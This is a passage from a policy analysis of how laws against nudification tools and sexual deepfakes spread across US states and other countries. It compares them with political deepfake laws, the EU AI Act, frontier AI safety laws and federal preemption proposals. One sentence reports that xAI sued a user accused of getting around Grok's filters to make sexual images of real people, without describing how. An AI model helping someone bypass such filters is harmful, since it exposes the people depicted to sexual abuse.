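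The appeal could affect other states' choices. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects it to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Eighth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in seven states, including Arkansas, so a ruling that companies must know about the misuse could threaten Arkansas's rule too. A company can discourage other states from copying a law by showing them that it will bring years of litigation, even without threatening to leave the state that passed it. Legislators elsewhere could also learn from the case which wording survives, before anyone knows whether the ban reduces abuse.

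### How Grok changed, and where

The Minnesota law is a direct test of whether a strict local rule changes a product everywhere, and so far it has not. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI switched off nudification for users in the state and added location-based controls. xAI said its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen more than 10 percent. Its rules already forbade users everywhere to nudify real people, so some of the extra moderation probably affects pictures that other states allow, such as those of bare-chested men.

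The law met some of Bradford's conditions. It was strict, and xAI could not avoid it by moving its offices, because the rule applied to what users in Minnesota could do. But the state has less than 2 percent of the American population, and xAI could tell which users were there. xAI said it could disable the feature selectively, and the state's brief used that statement to argue that the law was easy to obey. A company that can easily obey a rule in one place has little reason to change its product anywhere else.

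X went further in January 2026, when it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user. The announcement came after two weeks of investigations, blocks and bad publicity in many countries, so no single government's rule explains it. X handled differences in the law country by country, saying in the same statement that it would use location blocks to stop users from generating images of real people in swimwear or underwear wherever that was illegal.

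Smaller suppliers have done the same. The deepfake site and nudification app that blocked British visitors in 2024 stayed open to other countries. OpenAI and Google do block requests for nude pictures of real people, as Köver describes, but they had these filters before the EU's ban took effect, so the ban cannot be the only reason for them.

The EU is a better candidate than Minnesota for a Brussels effect because its market is far larger and its maximum fines are much higher. But its ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and companies that can identify users in Minnesota can also identify users in the EU, so they could restrict their tools only there. If Grok and its competitors begin refusing the same requests in countries without a ban, without a new scandal to explain the change, that would be evidence of a Brussels effect.

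xAI has also tried to put the responsibility on users. In July, shortly before it challenged Minnesota's law, it sued a user whom it accused of getting around Grok's filters to make sexual images of real people. The state cited such suits to argue that xAI cannot speak for its users' free-speech rights, since its interests conflict with theirs. They also fit the approach of most state laws, which punish individual users.

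### App stores, payment firms and hosts

Nudification services depend on much larger companies. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which the publication Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudification websites, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Any of these companies could make the sites much harder to run, often in many countries at once, by refusing to serve them.

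App stores have acted mainly after bad publicity. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Users had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times worldwide, and the apps had earned $117 million, a share of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of apps after the press covered the findings. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Removal from Apple's store would be a more immediate problem for a chatbot company than a penalty in one American state.

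American states have pressured these companies without passing new laws. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general signed a letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools and images. They also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, because searches for terms like "undress apps" led to the tools. The letters went to companies that most state laws don't cover, but it is unclear how much the payment firms changed in response.

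When one company acts alone, users can often go to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people in April 2025. Users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger platform for sharing AI models.

### Displacement to permissive countries

If sellers of banned tools move to countries without a ban, those countries may feel pressure to pass one too. In *The Global Diffusion of Law*, Simmons, Lloyd and Stewart (2018) studied a similar process in the spread of laws against human trafficking. They argue that governments saw trafficking mainly as organised crime that a neighbour's crackdown could push across their own border. The pattern of adoption fits this argument, because countries followed others they were connected to by road, and traffickers would use those roads to change their routes. A government could therefore have a reason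 to copy its neighbour's law even if it didn't admire that neighbour or know whether the law worked.

The same argument is much weaker for nudification tools. When traffickers change their route, the harm moves with them. But if a nudification website moves from Britain to Serbia, for example, Serbian women are in no more danger, because the site was already available there. British women may be no safer either, unless regulators also block the site. A shared language, app store or payment system is probably the closest equivalent to the roads used in trafficking, and these can connect distant countries.

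Some evidence suggests that tools stay available after a ban, but there is little evidence that sellers have moved because of one. In August, while Minnesota was enforcing its law, FOX 9 found that Grok refused to make explicit images but some other apps still produced them. The sellers of those apps may have been based abroad all along, or may have expected nobody to sue them. The British tool offence and the EU ban are too new to show where sellers go.

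Countries also have little to gain by attracting these businesses. Indicator estimates that nudification apps bring in about $36 million a year, so even a government that attracted the whole industry would collect very little tax and would face a good deal of foreign criticism. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible legal losses over Grok's images and other claims, according to Minnesota's brief. That is over 14 times the estimated annual revenue of nudification apps. Competition between countries is therefore more likely to weaken rules that also apply to large AI companies than rules that apply only to nudification apps.

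## Which features of the problem made these laws spread

The companies that sell nudification apps are too small to resist regulation much, and people who share fake nudes of their colleagues don't lobby against it. These features of the problem, which don't depend on any particular government, may explain much of why the laws spread so fast. Political scientists call a policy's own features its attributes, and several studies have tested whether they predict how fast a policy spreads, mostly by comparing dozens of policies across the American states.

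### Rogers's five attributes

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how people take up new ideas and products, argued that five attributes affect the speed. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion* lists them:

- Relative advantage: how much better the new thing seems than what it replaces.
- Compatibility: how well it fits existing values and practices.
- Complexity: how hard it is to understand and use.
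- Trialability: whether people can try it on a small scale first.
- Observability: whether others can see its results.

*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden, 2011) tested this list on 27 criminal justice policies that spread among the states between 1973 and 2002. It found that attributes such as relative advantage, complexity and compatibility with past practice affected how likely a state was to adopt a policy, how much states learned from one another, and how much adoption followed geography.

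A law against sharing synthetic intimate imagery does very well on those three attributes. It has a clear advantage over older laws that didn't cover fabricated images, it fits the revenge-porn laws that nearly every state already had, and a legislature can write it in a few words. It does badly on trialability and observability, because a state can't easily try out a new crime on a small scale and no published figures yet show whether these laws reduce abuse. The laws spread faster than they probably would have if all five attributes mattered equally. Trials and visible results matter mainly to legislatures that want to learn before they act, and few seem to have waited for evidence on this subject.

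### News coverage and complexity

Nicholson-Crotty (2009), in *The Politics of Diffusion*, focused on a policy's complexity and its salience, meaning how much attention the subject gets. He argued that legislators have the most to gain from acting quickly when voters are paying attention and the policy is simple enough to pass without much expert advice. Of the 57 policies he studied, the salient and simple ones were the most likely to spread fast.

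Under one test, a policy spread fast if more than half of its adopters acted in the first third of the period over which it spread. By that test the laws on synthetic intimate imagery were slow, even though 44 states have one covering adults, because only about five of those states had one by the end of 2021. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (Mallinson 2016) found the opposite problem with bottle deposit laws, which counted as fast because ten of their 11 adopters acted early, although 39 states never adopted them.

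Mallinson instead scored 172 policies on a continuous scale that also accounts for states that never adopt. Policies spread faster when the *New York Times* covered their subjects more. But simple policies spread more slowly when more people told the polling firm Gallup that the subject was the country's most important problem. The imagery laws fit this pattern fairly well. School cases and the fake images of Taylor Swift got heavy news coverage, but few Americans would name deepfakes as the country's most important problem.

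*Policy Diffusion Speed* (Menon and Mallinson, 2022) repeated the analysis with a larger database and again found that complexity weakened the effect of salience. The result varied widely among the datasets in that database, which makes the evidence on salience less solid. Mallinson also found that policies in general have spread faster since about 1965, so some of the imagery laws' speed may be unrelated to their attributes.

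Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, tried to separate outside pressure from influence between states. In his model, the yearly rate at which the remaining states adopt a law is:

a + b × (share of eventual adopters that already have the law)

Here a stands for outside pressure, such as a federal mandate, and b for contagion between states. Gray's contact model is the case in which a is zero. Boushey estimated both numbers for 81 policies:

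| Policy or group of policies | Contagion (b) |
|---|---|
| Amber Alerts, which broadcast news of abducted children | 3.01 |
| Child welfare, average of 8 policies | about 1.3 |
| All 81 policies, average | 1.03 |
| Smoking rules, average of 3 policies | 0.35 |
| Professional licensing, average of 5 policies | 0.27 |

If states continued to adopt Amber Alert systems at the rate reached when half of the eventual adopters had one, about 78 percent of the remaining states would adopt within a year. At the same point, the figure for an average licensing law is about 13 percent.

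Boushey's explanation is that child welfare laws are popular and easy to understand, while professions organise against rules on their own work. But Boushey compared small groups, and the differences between them fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Laws on synthetic intimate imagery may have shared some of the advantage of child welfare laws, because legislators often heard about the problem from schoolgirls and their parents.

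Neither an S-curve nor a high b proves that states copied one another. The model treats outside pressure as constant, so fitting it to the imagery laws would probably produce a high b even if the spread of nudification tools had caused every adoption.

### Popular victims and unpopular offenders

Criminal laws also differ in whom they help and whom they punish. Boushey (2016), in *Targeted for Diffusion?*, studied 44 criminal justice policies that states adopted between 1960 and 2008, using newspaper coverage to code how popular and powerful each policy's target group was. States were more likely to adopt policies that helped popular and powerful groups or burdened weak and marginalised ones. The effect depended on national attention to crime, and neither the timing nor the closeness of state elections explained it.

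Peay (2024), in *The People's Intervention*, calls such policies "congruent" because their benefits and burdens match how people see the group concerned. Peay studies an exception, the police reforms that the Black Lives Matter movement won despite this tendency.

Boushey's finding fits the sharing offences reasonably well. The best-known victims are schoolgirls and a very popular singer, and hardly anyone defends the people who shared the images. His data end in 2008, long before these laws existed, so his theory could have predicted their popularity.

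Many offenders in South Korea and in the American school cases have been children, who are harder to dislike than adults. A legislator who pictures an anonymous adult abuser may be more willing to vote for a long prison sentence than one who pictures a 14-year-old student. The offenders' age may matter more for sentencing than for whether a state passes a law at all.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered another way to predict opposition in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on a large one:

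| | Many people benefit | A small group benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Many people pay | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Client politics, such as farm subsidies |
| A small group pays | Entrepreneurial politics, such as pollution limits on factories | Interest-group politics, such as labour law |

Wilson expected policies in the "entrepreneurial" group to be hard to pass. A factory owner has a strong reason to oppose a pollution limit, while each person who breathes the air has only a weak reason to push for it. Passing such a policy usually takes a scandal or a determined campaigner who can get the public's attention.

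A sharing offence seems to fit this group only in part. Offenders bear nearly all the burden and everyone who might become a victim benefits, but Wilson also assumes that the small group will organise, and offenders can't do so without identifying themselves. His argument applies much better to a ban on chatbots that make such images, because an AI company can hire lawyers and lobbyists openly. Wilson's scheme is therefore more useful for distinguishing these two kinds of rule than for explaining why the sharing offences were so easy to pass.

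### A close comparison: political deepfakes

Comparing the intimate imagery laws with similar laws that did less well is a better way to test why they spread than listing their attractive features afterwards. Laws on political deepfakes, which restrict AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show candidates saying or doing things, are a useful comparison because they concern the same technology and the same legislatures considered them in the same years.

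By July 2026, 33 states had passed a law on political deepfakes and 48 had passed one on sexual deepfakes, according to Ryan. These totals are not quite comparable, because the 48 include states that protect only children, and the 33 include Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws are no longer in effect.

Public Citizen lists election deepfake bills separately, which allows a fairer comparison with intimate imagery laws that protect adults. At the end of 2023, five states had a law on political deepfakes and nine had one on synthetic intimate imagery of adults. By October 2025, the totals were 28 and 44. In those 22 months, 23 of the 45 states without a political law adopted one (51 percent), and 35 of the 41 states without an imagery law adopted one (85 percent). The political laws also spread quickly, so a shared trigger, such as better AI tools, probably explains part of both increases.

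The table compares the two kinds of law on five features that could explain the difference. The ratings are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Feature | Sharing offence for sexual images | Political deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Strong: a particular person appears in the image | Mixed: the candidate is identifiable, but deceived voters mostly are not |
| Disliked offenders | Strong, though many are teenagers | Weak: they may be campaigns, supporters or comedians |
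| Existing statute to amend | Strong: revenge-porn laws | Mixed: rules on campaign advertising |
| Low cost to the state | Strong: existing police and courts enforce it | Strong: courts or election officials enforce it |
| Little organised opposition | Strong | Weak: free-speech groups and satirists sue |

Neither low cost nor party politics explains the difference. Both kinds of law cost little, and Public Citizen reports that election bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed one.

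Opposition is a more plausible explanation. Virginia was the first state to act on sexual deepfakes, but its governor vetoed two bills on election deepfakes in March 2025. Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024, and the state did not pass a law until June 2026. Ryan reports that a federal judge struck down California's election deepfake law in 2025 and that the state has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. One of the challengers was Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. A court also struck down Hawaii's law.

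American courts give political speech, including satire and many false statements, very strong protection. They have been more willing to uphold laws on intimate images, as Minnesota's supreme court did with that state's revenge-porn law. But court rulings against political deepfake laws explain little of the gap in adoption between the two kinds of law, because most of that gap had opened before the final ruling in California. Five more states passed political deepfake laws in 2026, after that ruling. Some legislatures may still have held back because they expected a lawsuit, but that would be hard to detect from the dates when laws passed.

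Legislators can also address political deepfakes more mildly, by requiring a label that discloses the use of AI. Most states permit political deepfakes that carry one, and Ryan counts only four states whose prohibitions lack this exception. A label deals with much of the harm if the main concern is that voters will believe the video, but it does very little for a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude of her. Legislators therefore had to choose between a ban and a label for political deepfakes, which added another point of disagreement.

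The electoral calendar, rather than opposition, may explain why fewer states adopted their first political law in 2025. Sixteen did so in 2024, a presidential election year, and seven in 2025. School cases kept happening whether or not there was an election. Legislators may also have mixed feelings about limiting what their own campaigns can publish, although they could be victims too.

New Mexico is one exception to the overall pattern. It passed a law on election deepfakes in 2024 but still has no law on sexual deepfakes, even though that should have been easier to pass. The two policies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

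The gap may also shrink. In the year to July 2026, five states joined the political group and three joined the sexual one. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) warn in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that conclusions often change as more states adopt a policy. For example, medical marijuana laws first seemed to spread between states with similar ideologies, but the effect disappeared in a later study that covered more adoptions. They also note that most studies sample policies that many states adopted. Boushey's 81 policies all reached at least ten states, so we can learn little from such studies about bills that failed nearly everywhere.

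### Do narrow bills pass more often?

Bills on elections and intimate images pass more often than broader bills on AI-generated media, according to CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which covers more than 400 bills on deepfakes and other synthetic media since 2019. CAID, a University of Denver group that tracks state AI legislation, argues that this is because the narrow bills have clear victims and can borrow from existing law, while broad ones may need new regulatory systems.

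Research on attributes would predict this, but the tracker is weak evidence for it. CAID describes the enactment rate for bills on intimate images as above average but does not give the figure. It identified about 40 of these bills by keywords in their titles, so a bill called "An Act relating to crimes" could contain a deepfake offence and be left out.

The tracker also misses many enacted laws. CAID lists no deepfake bills in Indiana, Maine or Michigan, but Public Citizen lists an enacted law on election deepfakes in each. CAID's breakdown includes only about 23 enacted bills of all kinds up to April 2026, when 31 states had passed a law on election deepfakes. CAID also lists the DEFIANCE Act as becoming law in 2024, although the House of Representatives has never passed it. With so many enacted laws missing, the tracker's success rates are unreliable, and the comparison between narrow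 and broad bills will be wrong if it misses more of one kind.

Even with perfect data, comparing narrow bills with broad ones could mislead, because sponsors may have kept their bills narrow in order to pass them. Following one bill as its contents changed would be more informative. In Alaska, both chambers passed SB 64 after legislators removed a provision on election deepfakes. In Ohio, a proposed offence with broad support has not passed, and it shares a bill with a watermark rule for AI companies. Neither case proves that the broader provision was the obstacle, but a collection of such cases could.

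### Earlier reforms of sexual offences

Laws that protect identifiable victims from disliked offenders have not always spread quickly. McMahon-Howard (2011), in *Does the Controversy Matter?*, followed four reforms of American rape law from 1970 to 2006. Two caused little controversy. The other two divided the feminists and law-and-order campaigners who had worked together on the first two, or set victims' rights against defendants' rights.

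| Reform | Controversial? | States by 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the requirement that the victim resisted | No | 41 |
| Making the offence gender-neutral | No | 38 |
| Redefining rape to include other forms of forced sex | Yes | 37 |
| Strictly limiting evidence about the victim's sexual history (a strong "rape shield") | Yes | 36 |

After 37 years, none of these reforms had reached as many states as the laws on synthetic images of adults did in just over six. Rapists were unpopular in the 1970s too, so something besides the unpopularity of offenders must have made the newer laws spread faster. Two possible causes are a sudden change in technology and the general increase in the speed of policymaking since then.

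The comparison understates how quickly the rape reforms spread, because McMahon-Howard counted only full versions. Eight western states, including California, passed weaker rape shields between 1974 and 1977. Counting every imagery law that bans sharing, however narrow, is closer to counting those weaker versions. If the count included only states that punish both creation and sharing, the imagery laws would also appear to have spread much more slowly.

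McMahon-Howard also found that passing a weak law could make a state less likely to pass a strong one later. For the controversial reforms, each earlier partial change cut a state's likelihood of redefining rape by 78 percent and of passing a strong rape shield law by 89 percent. A state with a 10 percent chance of redefining rape in a given year would have about a 2 percent chance after one partial change. Partial changes had no significant effect on the uncontroversial reforms. McMahon-Howard suggests that legislators treated a weak law on a divisive subject as a compromise and did not want to reopen the debate.

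This could happen with synthetic intimate imagery. Legislators who have outlawed sharing it may feel they have dealt with the problem and leave private creation or tools alone. But Minnesota passed a law on sexual deepfakes in 2023 and banned nudification technology three years later, and England extended its law from sharing to creation and then to tools. Both places had active campaigners who thought the earlier law was not enough.

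Controversy had less effect on how states responded to their neighbours. For both uncontroversial reforms and one of the controversial ones, each bordering state that had passed the reform made a state 34 to 43 percent less likely to pass it. If the imagery laws spread the same way, a map of early adopters would be a poor guide to which states came next.

How people describe an offence can matter as much as how serious it is. Simmons, Lloyd and Stewart describe the view of human trafficking as organised crime, which gave even governments that cared little about foreign victims a reason to ban it. Politicians can likewise support the same bill against synthetic intimate imagery for different reasons, such as fighting crime, protecting children or defending women's rights.

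### Where the agreement ends

Almost everyone agrees that nobody should post a realistic fake nude of a colleague online, but the lopsided votes for these laws are weak evidence that people agree on the details. A legislator has to accept or reject a whole bill, and a political opponent can easily describe a vote against it as a vote for abusers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had only two opponents in the House, although digital rights groups objected to its takedown section. Only one Minnesota representative voted against the state's ban on nudification technology, and that ban is now being challenged in court.

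Each step beyond sharing changes the features that made the first laws easy to pass:

- Private creation often leaves nobody to complain, and searching someone's computer for the image raises a privacy objection that hardly applies to a public post.
- Satire gives the maker a respectable motive. A fake picture of two presidents in bed together is both a sexual image and a political comment, and it can attract the same defenders as a political deepfake.
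- Takedown errors put a cost on people who have done nothing wrong, such as a journalist whose lawful post disappears. These people have organised groups to speak for them.
- Tool bans affect companies that can afford to fight them, along with adults who consent to an edited picture of themselves.

The imagery laws have spread furthest where none of these objections applies. Offences for sharing the images are now common, while bans on creating them privately and rules for technology companies are much less common.

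The objections are of different kinds, and some have fairly simple answers, such as a way to contest removals or an exception for images made with consent. These changes might win over critics who support a law's aim but not its wording. They would also make the law longer and harder to draft, so it would lose some of the simplicity that helped the sharing offences spread.

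## How broader AI rules have spread so far

Broad AI rules have few of the features that helped the sharing offences spread. They are long and technical, they bind companies that can afford lobbyists, and most of the harms they address have no identifiable victim who could testify. Research on policy attributes therefore suggests that they would spread slowly. Comprehensive laws, which sort many uses of AI by risk, did spread slowly. By December 2026 few governments had passed one, and some of those had since delayed or weakened it. Safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, spread faster at first, reaching three large American states in just over nine months.

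### Comprehensive laws

The EU AI Act is the best-known comprehensive AI law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and places few requirements on most other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The bans started to apply in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025.

The high-risk duties are the largest part of the Act, and companies still don't have to follow them. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which also added the ban on nudification tools, delayed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. EU governments approved the delay on 29 June 2026. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that the rules burdened European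 business.

| Government | Law passed | Position since then |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | May 2024 | Partly in force; high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado | May 2024 | Delayed to June 2026, then replaced by a narrower law that starts in January 2027 |
| South Korea | December 2024 | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
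| Vietnam | December 2025 | In force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |

Colorado's original law would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Its replacement mostly requires them to tell people when AI influences such a decision and to give those who lose out an explanation and a human review. South Korea's AI Basic Act is much milder than the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-impact" uses and requires labels on AI-generated content, but its largest fine is 30 million won, the same as the maximum fine for possessing a sexual deepfake.

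Other governments dropped the idea or put it off:

- Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, and the government did not revive it.
- Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025.
- Texas legislators started with a broad draft and passed a much narrower law in June 2025. It mainly bans AI made with the intent to cause particular harms, including systems made solely to produce unlawful sexual deepfakes.
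- Australia proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in 2024, then decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely on existing laws.
- The UK's Labour government promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had still not introduced a bill when Parliament banned the supply of nudification tools in April 2026.

Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not approved it more than a year later. Canada, Australia and the UK went ahead with laws on synthetic intimate imagery while setting general AI laws aside.

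Emulation probably best explains the early adoptions, because nobody could have learned from the EU's results yet. Colorado's governor signed the state's law four days before the EU gave the AI Act final approval, and South Korea's Assembly passed its law before any part of the EU Act applied. Colorado's law also shared the EU's "high-risk" category and the term "deployer".

But some of the apparent copying comes from a shared source, which is Galton's problem again. The EU and Colorado define AI in almost the same words because both drew on a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Illinois used nearly the same definition in 2026, in a very different kind of law. The long debate in South Korea over its own bills suggests that the EU influenced the content of South Korea's law more than the decision to pass one.

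Competition fits the delays and refusals better. Virginia's governor said the bill would discourage investment and new jobs. Colorado's governor signed that state's law but wrote in a letter that he worried about its effect on technology companies. The Commission presented the Omnibus partly as a way to help European firms compete. These statements don't prove that competition was decisive, because politicians may talk about investment when they have other reasons, and the EU's standards really were late. But nobody made a similar argument for delaying a sharing offence.

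### Safety laws for frontier developers

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law failed when the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. Wiener then turned a different bill, SB 53, into a law mainly about disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 writes into law what the big companies already say they do. That kept compliance costs low and gave the companies less reason to fight the law.

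New York and Illinois followed. The table draws on *The new frontier* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals; *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster; and *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
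| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

New York offers some of the clearest evidence of borrowing in AI law. In June 2025, its legislature passed its own bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to replace much of the text with California's but keep several of New York's provisions.

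The copying extends to arbitrary numbers. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's original bill used 100 people, so the state almost certainly took the lower number from another state's law. All three laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but this is weaker evidence of copying between states because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used that threshold.

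Hochul's official reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) gives more weight to heavy lobbying by technology companies and reports that the result goes no further in substance than California's law. The final Act still differs from California's law in places. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that it creates a new office in the state's financial regulator with power to write further rules.

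Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two but added an annual audit by an independent firm, a clear case of reinvention. Illinois was the third state to act, and it required more of companies than the first two had, which runs against the usual worry about regulatory competition.

Emulation best fits this family of laws. New York agreed to use California's text before SB 53 had taken effect, and Illinois had less than six months of California's experience to draw on, so neither could have learned much about results. They did learn that a governor would sign the text and that companies could tolerate it. Competition also shaped New York's version. IAPP calls the alignment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", after the Brussels effect, and it resembles the stage of that effect at which companies lobby for matching rules.

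So far, frontier laws have spread faster than laws on synthetic images of adults did at the same stage, when the third state acted about two years after the first. But the early frontier states may not be a good guide to the rest. Democrats controlled the whole state government in all three, and each has one of the five largest state economies. Texas and Florida, the other two states in the top five, have Republican governments and no such law. Support is not limited to one party, though. A Republican introduced a frontier bill in Michigan in 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the Illinois law as bipartisan. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report from late October, still lists only the same three states with frontier laws.

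Counting states probably understates how far these rules reach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* likewise predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, a legislator in Oregon has little reason to spend time on a fourth law, because voters there can already read the safety plans that California makes companies publish. By contrast, a California law against sharing synthetic intimate images does not help a victim whose abuser lives in Oregon.

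There is also more agreement on disclosure than on details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. It finds growing consensus on the broad approach but disagreement over definitions and scope. For example, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

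### The federal push for preemption

Preemption could stop the spread of state AI laws or replace them with a federal version. Congress first came close to preemption in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The White House and members of Congress have since proposed several versions. The table compares the four whose scope is clearest.

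| Proposal | State laws it would displace or challenge | State laws it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Those that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Those that make AI easier to develop or use |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" | In the law it asks Congress for: child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI |
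| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that regulate AI development or punish developers for other people's misuse | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; states' own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws and common-law claims |

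The executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, the order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome. It also threatens to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, the kind of pressure Congress once used to raise drinking ages. The threat did not stop Illinois or New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. It may have discouraged less committed states from introducing bills, but there would be little evidence of that.

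The March framework asked Congress to turn these aims into law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that combined preemption with federal safety rules. It closely followed the three state laws, so Congress would have taken over a policy the states had written. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and state attorneys general could still help enforce the rules. This resembles the snowball effect that Shipan and Volden found with antismoking rules, except that Congress would also stop the states from going further.

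Trahan's office also named two California laws that the draft would displace without creating an equivalent federal duty. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The other requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate, and the draft would override part of it. The watermark law matters for Ohio because the state's stalled bill on synthetic intimate imagery contains a similar rule.

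Most existing laws on synthetic intimate imagery would survive the June draft, because they regulate what people do with AI rather than how companies develop models. Rules on companies that supply the tools would be less secure. Minnesota's ban covers services that let users nudify pictures, which looks like a rule on deployment. Tennessee's also covers producing a tool designed for that purpose, so a company could argue that it regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. Arkansas's rule would be in more danger under the March framework, because it makes a provider liable for images that other people make with its technology.

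Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft met immediate criticism, including from a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would set uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the act's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

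Senators were negotiating a separate bill. A September draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election unless the parties agreed, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The only AI measure Congress might pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of the preemption bills since.

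Cruz's partner in the talks was Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act with him. That act became law 11 months after they introduced it, so an inability to work together is unlikely to explain their failure on AI safety. Preemption gave each party something to lose, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act left state laws on synthetic imagery in place.

### What research on AI bills has found

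The main statistical study of state AI laws predates the frontier laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022. States enacted 27 of them, or 15 percent. The study uses event history analysis to explain the adoptions.

States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. The inflation result is fragile because it uses the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it depends on differences between a handful of years. States with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt, though both results were significant only at the 10 percent level.

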